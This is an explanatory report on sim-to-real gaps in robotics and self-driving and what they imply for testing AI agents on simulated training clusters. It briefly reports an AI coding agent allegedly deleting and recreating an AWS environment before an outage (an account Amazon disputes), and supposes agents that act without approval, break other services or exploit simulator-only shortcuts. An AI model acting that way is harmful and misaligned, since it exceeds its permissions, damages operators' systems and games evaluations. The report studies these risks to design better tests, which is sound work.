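# Sim-to-real gaps in robotics and autonomous driving, and what they teach about testing AI agents on simulated clusters

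## Simulated clusters and the sim-to-real gap

A simulated cluster stands in for the large groups of linked computers on which companies train AI models. Engineers use it to test agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task. Here the task is to find out why a cluster has failed and sometimes to repair it. The simulated cluster may be a small live system that the testers break on purpose, a recording of one failure, or an emulated network. It always differs from the real cluster in some way, and the sim-to-real gap consists of the differences that change how well an agent performs. Robotics researchers have studied this gap since the 1990s, and developers of self-driving cars face it too. Together they have a long record of systems that did well in simulation but worse outside it.

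### Training clusters and why jobs on them fail

A training cluster consists of servers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Each node typically holds eight accelerators, which are chips built for neural network arithmetic, and most of these are GPUs. In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the data. At the end of every step, all copies must receive the same update. Each GPU computes a gradient, which indicates how the model should change based on that GPU's data. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the gradients and returns the sum to every GPU.

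All-reduce is a collective operation, meaning that every GPU in a group takes part. Most libraries for collective operations make all the GPUs in the group synchronize before the operation starts, according to *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025), so one late GPU holds up the rest. Engineers also split large models by layer and within layers, and each split adds another point where GPUs wait for each other. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a slow GPU delays the others that share its layers, then its whole copy of the model, and then all the other copies.

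Such delays are common. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and estimated how long each would have taken with no slow workers. Of these jobs, 42.5% were at least 10% slower than that estimate, and the worst wasted 45% of their resources. The delays more often came from engineers dividing the model unevenly, some workers receiving longer texts than others, or a program pausing to free unused memory than from broken servers.

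In ordinary synchronous training, every GPU must be healthy at once, so an outright failure in one stops the job and sends all of them back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Larger clusters are interrupted more often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average, or about 44,000 hours. With 100,000 links, the first failure comes in under half an hour.

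Meta's engineers have since described training at that scale in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). They report one failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. They report that redesigning the job so that only part of it restarts raised this to 80%. They also list the causes of 678 interruptions on a job of about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory accounted for 22.9% and devices on the servers' internal bus for 18.0%. Automatic systems handled many of these well. The 37 interruptions from numerical errors were harder to handle because some faulty chips produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

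A person or agent investigating a problem works from telemetry, the metrics, logs, traces and events that a running system records about itself. Root cause analysis is the search for the original fault behind the symptoms. In a post about its DGX Cloud service, NVIDIA sorts the problems model builders see into crashes, hangs and slowdowns, and advises them to compare telemetry from the whole cluster, the single node and the training program. If a job fails with the same numerical error at the same step and in the same worker position, but on different machines each time, the cause is probably the program. An error that keeps returning on one machine without that pattern probably comes from the hardware.

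The evidence can also mislead. A slow GPU shows the *shortest* all-reduce time in its group, because it arrives last and doesn't have to wait for the others. Salpekar and colleagues built a diagnosis tool that looks for this pattern, but an agent that picked the longest time would blame a healthy machine.

### The cost and risk of testing on a real cluster

Amazon's prepaid price for one H100, a widely used GPU, was $5.97 an hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, 1,024 GPUs cost about $6,100 an hour. A modest comparison of five agents on fifty faults, with three half-hour repeats each, would take 375 hours and cost about $2.3 million. An operator that owns its GPUs pays less but gives up the training they would otherwise have done. Spare capacity is also hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and a rush to secure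 supply in 2026. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues did not repeat their full-scale restart measurements because the runs used too many resources, even though they knew that some steps vary a great deal from one attempt to the next.

An agent that is allowed to repair a system can also break it. Amazon Web Services had a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon disputes this account, blames user error and calls the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. Whichever account is right, the hazard is familiar in network operations. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that finishes its task but silently breaks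 someone else's service has, in practice, caused an outage.

Testers could instead wait for real incidents and have an agent observe them, but each incident happens only once, in one state of the cluster, so they can't test a second agent on the same incident.

### Three kinds of simulated cluster

Most stand-ins for real clusters begin with fault injection, deliberately causing a failure in a running system to test the response. Engineers also do this on real hardware. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of training jobs, each using a few hundred GPUs, and their diagnosis tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. All of those failures made the job hang, so the figure doesn't cover slowdowns or wrong numbers.

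A small live system with injected faults applies the same method at lower cost. *SREGym* (2026), for example, gives agents 90 problems on running cloud software. The agent can query the system, change something and see the effect. However, no two runs are quite alike. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cloud-OpsBench* that the same injected fault may vary in severity, duration and spread, depending on what the system was doing at that moment. Two agents given the same fault may therefore face different tests. Every run also needs a clean start, a warm-up, a check that the fault has taken effect, and a restoration afterwards.

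Snapshot replay removes that variation. Wang and colleagues inject each fault once in a live system and record what the diagnostic tools return. All later agents get their answers from the recording, so they see the same evidence, and a run needs little computation beyond the agent's own. But a recording cannot respond to a repair, so this method tests only diagnosis. Both examples use ordinary cloud services, not training jobs.

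An emulated network is closer to the infrastructure used for training. Testers run network devices as software, in containers on ordinary computers, and connect them as a data centre would. NetOpsBench, an open benchmark for agents that troubleshoot networks in AI data centres, works this way. Its paper, *Open Arena for NetOps in AI Infrastructure*, describes how the benchmark injects controlled faults while the network runs and lets the agent query live telemetry: test messages between endpoints, routing state, traffic counters, system logs and the output of switch commands.

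NetOpsBench's *Benchmark Methodology* describes networks of four sizes, from 4 switches and 2 client machines to 20 switches and 64 clients. The twelve fault types cover broken or unstable links, routing mistakes, lost or corrupted packets, access rules and dead devices. The agent has to state whether there is a fault, which device and interface it affects, and what type it is. Naming the correct device earns half the score for a case and naming the correct interface earns the other half, but only if the agent first recognizes that there is a fault. In cases with no fault, a false alarm earns zero. The largest set has 48 cases with a fault and 4 without, so an agent that always reported a fault without locating it would be right about whether one existed 92% of the time but earn nothing for location.

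None of the twelve fault types in NetOpsBench is a GPU failure. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions, though network trouble may also have caused some of the 9.0% that the engineers logged as communication timeouts. NetOpsBench therefore tests an agent on a small part of what stops training jobs. Its networks are also small, but Bracciale and colleagues argue that the number of devices matters less than the amount of configuration that coexists on them. They estimate that a production network has 100,000 to a million configuration items, far more than existing test networks have, and warn that conclusions from toy systems may not hold at production scale.

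### The reality gap in robotics and driving

The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, which develops robot controllers by artificial evolution. A program scores many controllers on a task, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats. A trained controller is now called a policy, meaning a mapping from observations to actions. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, describes typical runs as requiring hundreds of thousands of evaluations, which is hard to manage with a physical robot. Simulation was the obvious alternative, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had already warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently.

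Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested this in *Noise and the reality gap*, though they neither define "reality gap" nor claim to have coined it. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, from measurements of the real machine, and used it to evolve small neural networks to avoid obstacles or find a lamp. They evolved one set of networks with no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, another with as much noise as the real robot showed, and a third with double that amount. An obstacle-avoidance run took about 40 minutes on a workstation, while the same trials on the physical robot would have taken 11 hours of driving.

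The researchers then loaded the networks onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Networks evolved with realistic noise averaged 8.0 on the obstacle task and 7.8 on the lamp task. Those evolved without noise averaged 6.2 and 5.6, and those with double noise averaged 6.8 and 5.4. These averages are rough, because each group had only five networks and the researchers scored them by their own judgement. The individual failures are more informative. One network evolved without noise had learned to turn exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept it circling the simulated arena for ever. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and it ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

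Roboticists still use simulators and the term "reality gap". In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) list safety, cost, repeatability and speed as reasons to simulate, noting that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once. They reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and use "performance gap" for the difference in how well a policy does in each. In their view, the performance gap can be small even if the simulator is inexact, as long as the policy tolerates the differences.

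Developers of self-driving cars came to rely on simulators largely because the events that matter most to them are rare and dangerous. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every hundred million miles driven. By a common statistical rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, and after a major change to the software those miles might no longer be valid evidence. In a simulator, the company can have a child run into the road as often as it likes and test each new version of the software in the same scenario.

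Clusters fail far more often than cars crash, so operators have plenty of incidents, but few of the rarer kinds. Meta's 678 interruptions included two cooling failures and one fault in a GPU's thermal parts, and one case is not enough to judge an agent.

### Training transfer and score prediction

People who ask whether a simulator is good enough may mean one of two things. A roboticist often wants to know whether a policy trained in simulation will work in the real world. Someone testing agents wants to know whether an agent's score in the simulator predicts its score on the real system. An agent built on a general-purpose language model may never have trained on a simulated cluster, in which case only the second question matters.

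Training on a simulated cluster can improve an agent's performance on a real one even when the simulator ranks agents wrongly. In an invented example, a company trains an agent in a simulator, and the number of real incidents it can repair rises from 40 to 70 out of 100. In the simulator, the trained agent repairs 95 of 100 incidents, while a rival that never trained there repairs 60. On the real cluster, however, the rival repairs 75, so a buyer who relied on the simulated scores would pick the worse agent.

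Suppose instead that the training had gone badly and the agent had only memorized its practice scenarios. It repairs 30 of 100 new incidents in the simulator and 30 of 100 real ones, while the rival repairs 74 in the simulator and 75 in reality. Although the training failed, the simulated scores closely predict real performance.

Three terms describe how well simulated scores predict real ones. The level gap is the simulated success rate minus the real success rate of the same agent or policy. In the first version of the case, it was 25 points for the trained agent and minus 15 for its rival. A ranking error occurs when the simulator puts two agents in a different order from the real system, as happened in that case. Sim-real correlation is how closely simulated scores follow real scores across several agents. A simulator that overstated every agent's success rate by 20 points would have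 a large level gap, no ranking errors and a perfect correlation. It would be much more useful to a buyer choosing between agents than to an operator deciding whether any of them is safe to switch on.

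## Listing where the simulator and the real system differ

The builder of a simulated cluster starts by listing the ways it differs from the real one. Some differences raise or lower every agent's score, while others favour one agent over another and so can cause ranking errors. A tester who has this list can guess the direction of the error before running anything on real hardware. Roboticists have made such a list for physical machines, and much of it has a counterpart in computing.

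### Causes of the gap in robotics

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap into perception, dynamics, actuation, and the design of the system around the robot. They define the dynamics gap as the average mismatch between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what really happens, taken over the states the real robot gets into and the actions it takes there. The perception gap is the same kind of average for sensor readings. Because both averages cover only situations that occur in reality, an error in a situation the robot never meets doesn't affect them. Likewise, a simulated cluster with a poor model of its cooling may still be good enough for testing agents on broken network cables.

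Depth cameras illustrate the perception gap. Real ones become less accurate with distance and lose data at the edges of objects, while many simulators add the same Gaussian noise across the whole image. A policy trained on this simpler noise may fail on real readings.

Errors in dynamics are common where surfaces touch. Simulators often reduce a contact to a few points with simple friction, and a gripper trained in such a simulator may let a real object slip. Simulators also rarely model how a battery's voltage drops under load, so a real robot that accelerates hard gets less force from its motors than it needs. The Khepera robot's exact ninety-degree turns are a documented failure caused by errors in dynamics.

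Most simulators also assume that a motor responds at once and in proportion to the command. A real motor lags, and the manufacturer's built-in filters and limits may change the command before it reaches the motor, so a fast robot jerks or overshoots. Messages can also arrive late or not at all. Engineers often program a robot to slow to a safe stop when it loses communication for too long, but simulators almost never include this, so the policy is not trained for it.

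System design covers safety mechanisms installed only on the real robot, such as virtual walls, and resets possible only in simulation, such as returning every object to its exact position. Similarly, a simulated cluster may leave out a production cluster's access rules, and its testers restore a clean state before each run.

Apart from the Khepera example, these are typical symptoms, not reports on particular robots. Researchers can't tell from the symptoms alone which cause matters most, so they have to remove the differences one at a time.

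### One car tested in four ways

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four test set-ups for a small model car on indoor tracks. In software simulation, both the car and its surroundings were virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, motion-capture cameras tracked the real car as it drove across the floor, and its driving system received computer-generated sensor data for its current position. In mixed reality, the system received the car's real sensor data with virtual objects added. In the fourth set-up, everything was real.

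The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, trained on nearly 180,000 real images from one room. The other was modular. It located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor, planned a path around them, and followed it. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room that was not in the camera network's training images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

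| Driving system and course | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
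| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, software simulation ranked the modular system first, but in reality the camera network did better. The camera network's level gap was minus 100 points on that course and plus 100 in the new room. These two large errors nearly cancelled, so its average gap over all runs was only minus 15 points. A tester who looked only at the average would have thought the simulator slightly pessimistic.

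The camera network probably failed in simulation because the simulated images looked unlike its training images. On a common scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the new room, the network did worse in reality than in simulation. The real background was unfamiliar to it, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator missed the problem because its scenery stayed the same.

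The researchers could locate the cause more directly for the modular system. They bypassed its sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, both in simulation and on the real car. All sixteen runs then succeeded, so the failures on the real car had come from perception. The simulated and real paths also became more alike. The largest separation between matched paths, averaged over the runs, fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

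The simulated car also turned inaccurately. Its left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Its right-turn radius was off by only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the developers had calibrated the simulator on right turns. Putting the real vehicle in the loop removed these errors, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the hard course. Fixing only the steering model would have removed a large, easily measured error without making the test any better at predicting success.

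Even a more realistic failure rate can be misleading. With the vehicle in the loop, the modular system failed twice in eight runs, which is closer than zero to the four failures in the real runs. But it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the real runs. Someone comparing a simulated cluster with a real one should therefore check which incidents an agent fails on, as well as how many.

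These results come from a few runs with one small car, and the simulator's images were not photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though larger or smaller ones. Their bypass experiment would be easy to copy on clusters. Testers could tell an agent which machine is faulty and ask it only to carry out the repair, both in simulation and on real hardware. If the success rates then matched, any difference seen when the agent had to find the fault itself probably came from the telemetry or from how the agent read it.

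### Recorded traffic that does not react

Developers can replay recordings of real roads instead of building a virtual world. The traffic is realistic until the tested car does something the original driver did not. The other cars then continue along their recorded paths, even if the tested car is in the way.

nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, offers three ways to use such recordings. In open-loop testing, the planner says where it would drive over the next eight seconds and gets a score for how close that is to the human driver's path. The planner never controls the car. In closed-loop testing, its decisions do move the simulated car, and the score depends on collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The other cars either follow their recorded paths or react according to a simple formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, which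 speeds up on an open road and slows down behind another car.

*NuPlan* (2021) introduced the benchmark and argued for closed-loop testing, using overtaking as an example. Whether a driver should finish the manoeuvre or drop back depends on what the other cars do next, and an open-loop test leaves that out. It also leaves out drift, the gradual build-up of a planner's own small errors.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, then compared planners in all three tests and found that those with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. One planner, a small neural network, received the tested car's own motion and the centre line of its route, but no information about other traffic. It scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test, the highest of any planner, and 50 in the closed-loop test with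 recorded traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, used as a planner, scored 38 and 76 on the same two tests. The network predicted the human driver's path well, but when it steered the car, its errors accumulated until the car left the road.

They also had the simulated car follow the original human driver's recorded path. This scored 94 with recorded traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. The path was the same both times. Only the other cars had changed, and a sequence of moves that had suited the original traffic suited the new traffic less well. (Neither score was perfect, partly because the simulated car sometimes drifted off the path.)

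Reactive traffic also has faults. Dauner and colleagues describe recorded cars as too aggressive because they ignore the tested car, and reactive cars as too passive because they stay strictly in the middle of the lane. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) adds that the Intelligent Driver Model may have an unfair advantage as a planner when nearly the same formula controls the surrounding traffic. Any such advantage was small in Dauner and colleagues' results, where switching from recorded to reactive traffic raised the model's score from 76 to 77 and lowered the best purely learned planner's score from 73 to 72.

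None of these planners drove a real car, so the experiments show only that two kinds of simulation can give conflicting results, not which closed-loop test is closer to real driving.

### What a recorded incident cannot answer

Snapshot replay is the cluster equivalent of testing a car on recorded traffic. It works better for diagnosis than for driving because reading a log usually doesn't change the cluster, while every move a car makes changes what it sees next. As long as an agent requests only data that was recorded, it sees what it would have seen during the live incident.

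A replay has no data to return when an agent requests something the testers did not record. Suppose a training job has slowed down, and the testers recorded the job's logs, each GPU's temperature and the counters on the network switches. One agent reads these and finds the bad link. Another wants to run a short all-reduce on each half of the machines, then keep halving the slow group. That is a sensible way to find a slow machine, but nobody ran those tests during the incident, so the recording has no results for them. The agent loses time if the replay returns an error, and may conclude that nothing is wrong if it returns an empty result. Either way, the score favours agents that investigate in the way the testers expected.

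A recording does not change in response to a repair either, so testers might compare the agent's steps with those of the engineer who solved the real incident. In this open-loop test, an agent could score well by imitating the engineer but be unable to recover when its first repair fails, much as the small neural network predicted human driving and still left the road. It could also score poorly for choosing a different repair that would have worked.

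In a recording, nothing changes while the agent is thinking. On a real cluster, the fault may spread in that time, another job may start, and an automatic system may restart the failed job. A live simulated cluster includes some of these changes, but its responses can be too convenient, like those of the simulated cars that yield too readily. For instance, the right command may always bring a complete recovery within seconds.

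### A table of differences for clusters

The table groups the main differences between simulated and real training clusters into six rows. The effects in the last column are inferred from how the two kinds of system work, not measured.

| Difference | Typical simulated cluster | Real cluster | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Few unrelated messages, complete readings, clocks that agree | Messages from other jobs, gaps, late or conflicting readings | Too high |
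| Timing and congestion | Tens of machines and little competing traffic | Thousands of machines that wait for each other, with congestion that comes and goes | Too high if the test lacks such faults; too low if overloaded test computers add delays of their own |
| Responses to actions | None in a recording; quick, complete recovery in a small live system | Slow or partial recovery, sometimes with a second failure | Too low for agents that ask unrecorded questions; too high for agents whose repairs have side effects |
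| Workload | One steady test job or artificial traffic | Many jobs that start, stop and change their demands | Too high, because almost any change points to the fault |
| Permissions | Full control, but few tools | Restricted access and approvals, but more tools | Too high with full control; too low if a needed tool is missing |
| Wrong restart | A few seconds and no lost work | Minutes of idle GPUs and work lost since the last checkpoint | Too high for agents that restart first and investigate later |

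Evidence from outside computing clusters supports the telemetry row. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, observe that simulated data often lacks the noise, variability and rare events of real data, and that artificial noise rarely reproduces the full complexity of real operation. A test that adds random errors to clean metrics may therefore still be easy. Real gaps in telemetry are often connected with the fault, as when a crashed machine stops reporting.

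Cluster size affects which problems occur and how they appear, as well as how long the search takes. In a job on two servers, one slow GPU delays fifteen others, and an agent can inspect all sixteen. In a job on thousands of servers, the same fault appears as a delay almost everywhere, and several unrelated machines may be slow at the same time. Some congestion arises only when many jobs send data at once, so a small test network may never produce it.

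Differences in permissions can raise or lower the simulator score, depending on the agent. In a simulator that grants full control, an agent that habitually asks for approval gains nothing by asking, while one that goes ahead without asking looks faster. On the real cluster, the access rules may block the second agent at its first step. A separate problem is that an agent may exploit a shortcut that exists only in the simulator.

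Counting the cost of restarts can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent repairs 80 of 100 incidents and restarts the job three times per incident on average, while another repairs 75 and restarts it once. If the score ignores restarts, the first agent ranks higher. Meta reported restarts of up to ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and at Amazon's H100 price, ten idle minutes on that many GPUs cost about $100,000. At ten minutes each, the first agent's 200 extra restarts would cost about $20 million. Testers can account for this without simulating the ten-minute wait by recording each restart and subtracting its real cost from the score.

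Several of the listed differences probably make simulator scores too high. It is safer to estimate the effect separately for each type of fault and each agent than to add the differences up and subtract a fixed number of points, because the error can change direction. In the same simulator, the model car's camera network scored far too low on one course and far too high on another.

### Comparing synthetic logs with real ones

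Telemetry is the easiest row of the table to check with numbers. In *SLS-BENCH*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) generated logs for 90 incidents and compared their statistics with those of real logs. Their benchmark tests how well an agent can read a log file averaging about 56,000 lines and write a report on what went wrong. The incidents come from cloud services, not training clusters.

Each test begins with a public report that engineers wrote after a real failure. A language model turns the report into a structured description of the system's components, the kinds of message each one writes, and the stages of the failure. The model then writes a program that produces the log. In one 43,368-line log, based on an outage in 2016, a database becomes overloaded 25 minutes in, the web servers fail their health checks, and visitors start to receive errors.

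The comparison relies on templates. A template is the fixed part of a log message with slots for the details, such as "user * logged in". Iakovlev and colleagues compared six properties of their logs with Loghub-2.0, a collection of real logs from 14 systems:

- the length of messages
- the number of different templates in a file
- the number of slots in each template
- the number of different values that appear in each slot
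- how far a few common templates dominate the file
- how well each template predicts the next one

The last property is 1 − H(next template | current template) / H(current template), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is near 1 if the current message almost determines the next and near 0 if it barely helps predict it.

The synthetic logs broadly matched the real ones in message length, slots per template and values per slot. But they had fewer templates, with a median of 27 per incident description, compared with 338 in the real Linux log and 626 in the Mac log. Iakovlev and colleagues expected this, because they simulated only the part of each system that mattered to the incident. In the real logs, a few templates also accounted for a much larger share of the messages, and the order of messages was easier to predict.

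These differences may affect scores in opposite directions. A log with few unrelated messages is easier to search, but an agent can shrink a repetitive real log by filtering out its most common lines, and this filtering works less well on the synthetic logs. The six properties also leave out a feature of the generator that probably makes the task easier. Each kind of message appears at a constant rate within a stage of an incident, and the rate jumps when the next stage begins. Real faults often build up gradually, so their start is harder to find.

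Two logs can agree on all six properties and point to different causes. Suppose one machine fails in a real log, and its name is swapped throughout with a healthy machine's name of the same length. Every statistic stays the same, but the evidence then points to the wrong machine. The comparison can therefore expose an unrealistic log but can't prove that the evidence in a log is realistic. Iakovlev and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, missing evidence and conflicting signals are hard to measure, and they rely on the original incident reports to supply them. They also compared their logs with real logs in general, not with the real logs of the same 90 incidents.

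They leave to future work a direct test of whether scores on synthetic logs predict performance on real incidents, but they did compare their ranking of models with those from two other benchmarks. On o11y-bench, where agents work with a live monitoring system, the rank correlation over 15 model configurations was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. On 51 cases from OpenRCA, which uses telemetry from real production systems, it was 0.90, but over only five models. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about one time in 24.

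The five models also ranged from a small open model to one of the strongest then available, and strong models tend to beat weak ones on almost any test. A buyer is more likely to be comparing agents of similar ability. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano changed places. Haiku led by 0.46 to 0.28 on the synthetic logs, but on the production telemetry it completely solved 4% of the cases and Nano completely solved 12%.

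## Building a library of test scenarios

A tester who knows where the simulator differs from the real cluster still has to decide which failures to test. A scenario is a test situation with a specified initial state, workload, events and success criterion. Developers of self-driving cars built libraries of scenarios because it would take too long to prove a car safe by counting the miles it drives.

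### Counting miles and counting incidents

The rough figure of 300 million miles without a death follows from a short calculation, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) set out in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance R of driving one mile without a death was 0.9999999891. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, their chance of driving n miles in a row without a death would be Rⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous, a developer needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

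n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, and not just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same formula gives about 4 million miles for them.

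The calculation holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

For an agent on a cluster, the equivalent of a death might be a harmful action, such as shutting down a healthy job. Suppose an operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the agent does this in fewer than 1% of incidents. With R = 0.99, the formula gives 298.1, so the agent must get through 299 incidents without a harmful action. If it takes one harmful action, the requirement rises to 473 incidents.

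Those numbers are much easier to reach than 275 million miles. Meta reported one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, and at that rate 299 incidents would occur in less than four days. But the result would apply only to the mix of faults that happened to occur. Only 2 of the 678 interruptions on Meta's smaller job were cooling failures. At that proportion, the operator would need about 100,000 interruptions to see 299 cooling failures, which would take three and a half years even at one failure every 18 minutes.

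A simulated cluster can produce cooling failures on demand, but running one scenario 299 times shows only how the agent behaves in that scenario. The formula applies only if the incidents are separate and drawn from those the agent will face. The count also restarts with each new version of the underlying language model, as it does with new software for a car.

### Describing a fault at three levels

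*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as using representative and safety-critical traffic situations, not only total mileage. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving that ended in 2019, organized such situations at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario gives a range for each thing that can vary, such as the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. The international standard ISO 34502 (2022) sets out how to use scenarios to evaluate the safety of automated driving.

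The same method works for clusters. This invented example describes a failing network link at all three levels.

| Part of the scenario | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A training job runs normally on a shared network | 16 to 128 servers; 0 to 5 other jobs | 64 servers; 2 other jobs |
| Workload | All GPUs exchange gradients after each step | 2 to 20 seconds per step | 8 seconds per step |
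| Event | A link starts to lose packets and the whole job slows down | Any link; 0.01% to 2% of packets lost; loss builds up over 0 to 60 minutes | Link from server 17 to its switch; 0.5% lost; loss builds up over 10 minutes |
| Success | The agent finds the link and restores the job's speed without harming other jobs | Time limit of 15 to 60 minutes | Agent names the link and restores 98% of normal speed within 30 minutes; both other jobs keep running |

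An experienced operator can read the functional version and say whether such faults happen. The logical version shows what the test leaves out, such as several links failing at once in this example. The tester can also vary the settings at random within the ranges, but has to exclude impossible combinations and should record how common the different values are, because a link that loses 2% of its packets may be far rarer than one that loses 0.01%.

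Developers of self-driving cars take their test scenarios mainly from crash records and recorded driving. Crash records cover only dangerous situations in which human drivers crashed, so they leave out situations that people handle easily but a computer may not. Recorded driving shows how often people brake hard or cut in, but it contains few crashes.

Cluster operators have similar sources with similar weaknesses. Engineers usually write detailed reports only on serious or puzzling failures, so a library built from reports will have too few routine failures. Automatic monitoring records many more incidents but may miss a chip that produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Neither source shows which new failures an agent might cause. Testers have to imagine those, for example by asking what would happen if the agent restarted the wrong server.

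No library can include every concrete scenario. Six things vary in the example: the number of servers, the number of other jobs, the step time, the link, the loss rate and the speed of onset. Ten values for each would make a million scenarios, and running them all on one simulated cluster would take 57 years at half an hour each. Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run, and they can pick rare ones more often than they would come up by chance.

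### Testing rare events more often

If testers deliberately include many rare, dangerous events, the agent or car will fail more often in the test than in reality. They can correct for this if they know how much more common they have made each event. Let P(x) be the probability of event x in reality and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over all failures in n tests

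In importance sampling, an event made a thousand times more common in the test counts for a thousandth as much, so on average the estimate equals the rate that ordinary testing would give.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied it to traffic. They simulated ordinary traffic from recorded driving. On a two-lane motorway, their test car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million trips of 400 metres. They then trained the surrounding cars to behave normally most of the time but make a dangerous move at selected moments. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary training taught the cars nothing, so the researchers discarded uneventful moments, removing 99.3% of the time steps in one comparison.

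With these trained cars around it, the test car crashed about once in 312 trips, some 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates for separate types of crash agreed with those in ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 91,000 trips on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. On a simulated roundabout, it took 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual cars of this kind on two test tracks.

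The weighted rate matches the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than simulated ones, both estimates will be wrong by the same amount.

A cluster tester can use a simpler version. Suppose silent numerical errors make up 1% of real incidents, and the tester runs 400 scenarios, of which 100 are silent errors. The agent fails 60 of these and 30 of the other 300, so its raw failure rate is 22.5%. Each failure on a silent error should count as 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, and each of the others as 0.99/0.75, or 1.32. The weighted total is 42 failures in 400, or 10.5%. A test of the same size with realistic proportions would give the same rate on average but include only four silent errors, too few to show how badly the agent handles them.

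The method needs an estimate of how common each fault is, which an operator can take from its own records. The method can't correct for a fault that the library leaves out, because the test produces no failures on that fault.

### When simple rules match advanced methods

A library can include many faults and still be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines public benchmarks for root cause analysis in cloud software, where an application consists of many small services that call each other. The paper introduces a deliberately simple diagnosis program. The program raises an alert if a metric goes well above its normal range, if a service takes several times as long as usual to respond, or if words such as "ERROR" become frequent in a service's logs. It then names the service with the most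 alerts as the root cause.

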